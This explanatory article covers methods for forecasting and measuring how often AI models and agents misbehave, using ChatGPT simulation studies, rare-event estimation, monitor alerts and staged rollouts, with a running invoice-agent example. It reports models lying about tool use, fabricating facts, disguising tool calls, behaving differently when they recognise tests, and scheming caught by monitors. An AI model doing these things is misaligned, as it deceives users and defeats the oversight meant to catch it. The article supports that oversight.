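Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories cover harmful content, such as harassment, and nine mostly cover forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. The sample leaves out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so it represents ordinary chat.

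OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) compares simulated deployment with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, as ways to predict changes in the rates of different kinds of harmful content. Across three releases, the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

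A much cheaper forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would do better than this for GPT-5.4. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. A few categories show why (all rates are per 100,000 turns):

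| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly a threefold rise in lies about tools, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer learns only after release which categories have changed.

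For a release criterion, the direction of forecast errors matters as much as their size. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. If the limit had been 20 per 100,000 turns, calculator hacking would have passed easily on its forecast but exceeded the limit in use. A developer could require a margin, such as a forecast no higher than a quarter of the limit. That margin would have been large enough for the error in every category except calculator hacking, but a margin chosen after seeing the errors looks more reliable than it is.

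The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue real user conversations with GPT-5.4. Any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates then had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that they had run the model through different software from the real product's, and say they have since fixed this.

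A developer can run a similar check before release by simulating the current agent on its own log. The current invoice agent makes 20 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices, so the simulation should give about 20. If it gives 5, the developer should repair the simulation before using it on the new release.

The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecast also weakens it slightly. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind but came too late to inform the release. The original March forecasts did not beat the old rates either (p = 0.64).

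Searching simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real test. The method would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, so the result is little evidence that the method would find rarer kinds of misbehaviour.

### When the model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also makes a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, which is a source of bias in most safety tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each of six groups of ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The ordinary tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request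 to produce a file called solution.py.

This biases a measured rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share a of test runs and does harm in those at g times its usual rate h. The measured rate is then

h_test = h × (1 − a + a × g).

If the model detects every test and fails a tenth as often when it does (a = 1, g = 0.1), the measured rate is a tenth of the real rate. More testing does not correct this, because every extra run has the same bias. After 30,000 clean test invoices, the 3/n rule would still give the developer of the invoice agent an upper bound, but the bound would apply only to the agent's behaviour when it detects a test.

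Nobody can simply correct for this, because a and g are unknown. In tests for scheming, where a model might secretly work against its developers, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The true share of test runs in which the model recognised the test could be much higher, since a model can recognise a test without writing it down. It could also be lower than the near-100% in the classification experiment, because the researchers there asked the question directly. The sign of the bias can also vary. In Anthropic's three cybersecurity incidents, the models mostly mistook real systems for part of an exercise and attacked them, so believing they were in a test made them more harmful.

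The invoice developer can reduce the problem by testing on copies of real invoices that keep the originals' stains, typing errors and missing order numbers. Invented invoices that all arrive on the same day from "Example Supplies Ltd" would be easy to recognise as fake.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat response is easy to regenerate because it depends mainly on the conversation. An agent's run is harder to reproduce because it may include hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files, websites and databases that have since changed. Giving an unreleased agent live access would also risk causing the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

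Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each tool call. They gave this simulator four aids: the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a language-model judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. When the simulator had no aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation as real 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

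The runs came from OpenAI's own employees using GPT-5.4 in the programming agent Codex. The team used roughly 120,000 runs for which it had a complete copy of the code. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words. The team then simulated GPT-5.5 on the same runs and forecast that it would misbehave more often in most categories.

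Williams and colleagues did not compare those GPT-5.5 forecasts with what GPT-5.5 did after release. The experiment shows that the simulated tools are realistic when a model repeats its own earlier steps, but it does not yet show that the method can forecast a new agent's error rate. The record of the original run is also less useful when the new model takes different steps, which is often when a forecast would be most valuable.

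Testing an invoice agent would raise the same difficulty. The log contains every email and supplier record that the old release opened, but a more careful release might write to a supplier the old one never contacted, and the simulator would have to invent the reply. If the invented replies always reveal a forged account, the new release will look safer than it is.

### Harms too rare to sample

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The company selling the invoice agent has a limit of 1 in 100 million for destroying payment records. Separate safeguards can supply part of the evidence that the agent meets such a limit, as in the nuclear guidelines. Researchers have also tried to estimate very small probabilities directly.

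One method is to oversample dangerous cases and reweight the results, as in the earlier test of three invoice types. If p(x) is how often case x occurs in use and q(x) is how often it appears in the test, each result gets the weight p(x)/q(x). With yᵢ = 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

r = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

For example, suppose 1% of the invoices an agent handles in use ask for a change of bank details for a known supplier. If these invoices make up half of a 10,000-invoice test, each gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the agent gets 1.1% of them wrong, or 55 of the 5,000, they add 55 × 0.02/10,000 to the estimated error rate, or 11 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of stratified sampling as a possible extension of their method. Stratified sampling misses any danger that the tester leaves out, because weights can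 only adjust for cases that are in the test.

The same formula works for a model's responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of language models to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model relative to the altered one. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered version does so once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the altered version would include about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of about 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the original model would usually include none.

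Angell and colleagues matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that small tests can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely response to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 responses per request. For one request, the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the rate across many users.

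The method needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before responding. In principle, it extends to longer exchanges by multiplying the weights of successive steps, but the products can vary enormously between runs, so a few unusual runs could determine the estimate. For example, a 200-step run with a weight of 0.9 at each step has a total weight of less than one in a billion. Testers also have to keep a deliberately unsafe agent away from real tools.

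### Extrapolating from near failures

A different approach uses tests in which nothing went wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that some requests come much closer to causing harm than others. They measure each request's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

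ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. For the riskiest requests, Jones and colleagues assume a straight line,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

and estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one request in n exceeds, Q(n), is where S equals 1/n. Solving for it and converting back to a probability gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a and p(n) = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

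Suppose the invoice developer tests 1,000 invoices and finds that the riskiest 1 in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong payment, while the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The line through these two points (a = −5.68, b = −19.5) gives:

| Number of invoices | Forecast chance of a wrong payment on the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
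| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A developer can thus predict from an error-free test that the agent would fail regularly on some invoices. To estimate a rate of harm, the developer needs the whole distribution of failure probabilities pᵢ, not only its worst case. The probability of at least one failure among n requests is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), and Jones and colleagues estimate it by drawing values of p from the test results and the extrapolated line.

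One test of this forecasting method used requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 requests of the probability for the riskiest of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes the share was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Forecasts of the probability of at least one failure, based on 1,000 requests, were typically off by a factor of about 20. Such a forecast is too imprecise to distinguish an agent that makes 0.8 errors per 10,000 invoices from one that makes 1.2, but it could be useful if the result is a thousand times above or below the limit.

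Later tests have been less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Schwarzer and Niekum point to the method's assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the tested cases and that the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. If a new type of forgery appears on 1 invoice in 10,000, a test of 1,000 invoices will probably contain none, and the other invoices provide no information about it, but deployment on a million invoices will include about 100 of these forgeries.

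Angell and colleagues had better results when they forecast the worst case on unseen requests, but their test was easier. They split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request had versions in both the test set and the set they were forecasting, and no kind of request could be missing from the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. The largest language model they trained this way had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's leading agents have. They also caution that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

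For still rarer events, the choice of method depends on whether an overestimate or an underestimate would do more harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate and did best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A developer deciding whether to release an agent that could destroy payment records would probably prefer the overestimate, and should certainly not treat an estimate of zero as proof of safety.

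### From alerts to a rate

Once an agent is in use, the developer can count real events, but only those that people or monitors detect. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the programming agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor had operated for five months and covered tens of millions of runs. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

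If the total was 20 to 90 million runs, and each conversation was one run, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 to 90,000 runs. This alert rate is not a rate of harm, because it includes the deliberate tests and any false alarms and leaves out everything the monitor missed. For the highest severity level, zero alerts in 20 million runs would give an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 7 million if the monitor caught every case. If it caught only one case in ten, the bound would be 1 in 670,000.

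OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 10, and they were a random sample of all cases, the monitor could still be missing up to 26% of cases. If there were 50, it could be missing up to 6%. But employees are most likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

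To turn alerts into a rate, a developer needs the share d of harmful runs that the monitor flags and the share f of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. If r is the true rate, the share of all runs flagged is q = r × d + (1 − r) × f, so

r = (q − f)/(d − f).

Suppose a monitor flags 300 of a million invoice-agent runs and catches 80% of harmful ones. About 250 runs were harmful if it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless runs, but only about 63 if it wrongly flags 2.5 in 10,000. When harm is rare, a tiny error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate several-fold, so it is better to have people check every alert. If they confirm 100 of the 300, the estimate is 100/0.8 = 125 harmful runs, regardless of the false-positive rate.

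The missed cases are harder to count. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen runs that the monitor did not flag and find no harm, up to 3 in 10,000 such runs could be harmful. In a million runs, that would be up to 300 missed cases, three times as many as the monitor found. To confirm the 80% figure, reviewers would have to show that the monitor missed no more than 25 cases, which would require reading 120,000 unflagged runs without finding any harm. Planting known errors takes far less work, so a reasonable compromise is to plant many kinds of errors and also read a smaller random sample, with extra attention to runs that the monitor nearly flagged.

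A forecast that matches the observed rate doesn't remove the need to check the grader for missed cases. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable. But if the grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the observed one.

Changes in detection can also look like changes in behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often relies on a model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or skip steps. If a new release of the invoice agent writes out less of its reasoning, and the share of errors detected falls from 80% to 40%, its recorded error rate will halve even if its true error rate is unchanged. The developer should measure d again for every release.

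### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by starting with close supervision and relaxing it as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing this with Nolla Health's AI system, which writes first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

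An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of later ones at random. Counting by class prevents a good record with one kind of drug from being used as evidence about another.

If every case goes well, these numbers support the following conclusions:

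| Cases without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1 in 84 | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 0.7% | 61% |

Checking the first 100 patients can reveal a system that often makes bad choices, but a system that harms 1 patient in 100 would harm none of them more than a third of the time. After 500 cases without harm, a rate of 1 in 100 is very unlikely, but 1 in 1,000 is still quite possible. That may be enough evidence for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild, but not for bank transfers with a limit of 1 harmful transfer in 10,000.

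Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a clean case. In the first stage the physician can stop a bad prescription, so the pilot measures errors in proposed prescriptions, not harm to patients. If the company counts a case as clean on the day of the prescription, it will miss any skin reaction that appears weeks later and any patient who is unhappy with the treatment and never comes back.

A developer can also use the 3/n rule to set the size of each stage. If the true rate is at the upper bound after n clean cases, the next m cases will produce about 3m/n harmful ones. Moving from 100 patients to the next 400 could therefore produce about 12 harmful prescriptions, though the later review may catch some in time to correct them. A developer that wants to risk no more than about three harm events per stage should at most double the total each time. Starting from 100 supervised invoices,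 the invoice agent would need nine doublings to pass the 30,000 clean cases required for its limit. At 4 million invoices a month, the agent could process that many within hours, but the developer should wait at each stage for suppliers to notice missing payments.

Random checks in the final stage are better at measuring a steady rate than at catching a new fault early. If reviewers check a random share s of cases, an average of 1/s harm events will have occurred by the time they sample one, however rare the harm is. With a 10% sample, that average is 10 events, and it takes about 30 to be 95% sure of having sampled one. A developer who cannot accept 10 severe losses has to check all the dangerous cases, such as large transfers, and sample only the rest.

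The legal terms add another safeguard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla Health (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts twelve months from the day the service opens. It disclaims state endorsement, and physically harmed patients keep their right to sue under laws that the agreement does not waive. A contract for the invoice agent could also specify which result sends the agent back to an earlier stage, such as two wrong payments above €50,000 in a month. Without such a rule, the developer would have to decide under commercial pressure whether a bad month was due to chance.

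### What outsiders need to check a rate

A single published number, such as "0.75 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices", is almost impossible to check. An outsider needs the parts from which the developer calculated it. For the invoice agent, a useful disclosure might look like this:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm event | Transfer to the wrong payee, for the wrong amount or paid twice, if found within 180 days |
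| Release and period | Release 7, from March to May |
| Exposure | 12 million completed invoices, with the number handed back to clerks listed separately |
| Forecast and date | 0.7 per 10,000, registered before release |
| Events found | 900, by severity and number of separate causes |
| Detection | Reviewers found 40 of 50 planted errors |
| Limit | More than 1 per 10,000 stops the release |

The 900 events give the advertised rate of 0.75 per 10,000. But reviewers found only 80% of the planted errors, so the best estimate is 0.94. Uncertainty in that 80% alone gives a range from 0.83 to 1.14. An outsider could conclude from this range that the agent may be over its limit, which the advertised rate alone doesn't show.

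Williams and colleagues published many of these details for GPT-5.4, including the definition of each category, the dates, the sample sizes, and every forecast beside its outcome. They also disclosed their mistakes, such as registering the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns when it was 267.7, an error that made their method look better. Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's counts, because the conversations are private.

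Customers of the invoice agent are in a better position, since each has its own payment records. A business with 50,000 invoices a year should expect five wrong payments at the limit of 1 per 10,000. If it finds 12, the chance of at least that many at the permitted rate is about 0.5%. But among 1,000 such customers, about five would find 12 or more by chance alone. Customers would have to pool their counts, including the low ones, to tell whether the agent exceeds the limit.

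Researchers without any records can run their own simulation. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The resulting rates were typically within a factor of about three of those in real ChatGPT use. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll therefore call for public collections of long runs with tools, which developers would check against their private data. The company selling the invoice agent could contribute a few thousand invoices, with the suppliers' consent, together with recorded tool results and its own measured error rate on them. If outsiders got a very different rate from the same invoices, they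 could ask the company to explain the discrepancy.
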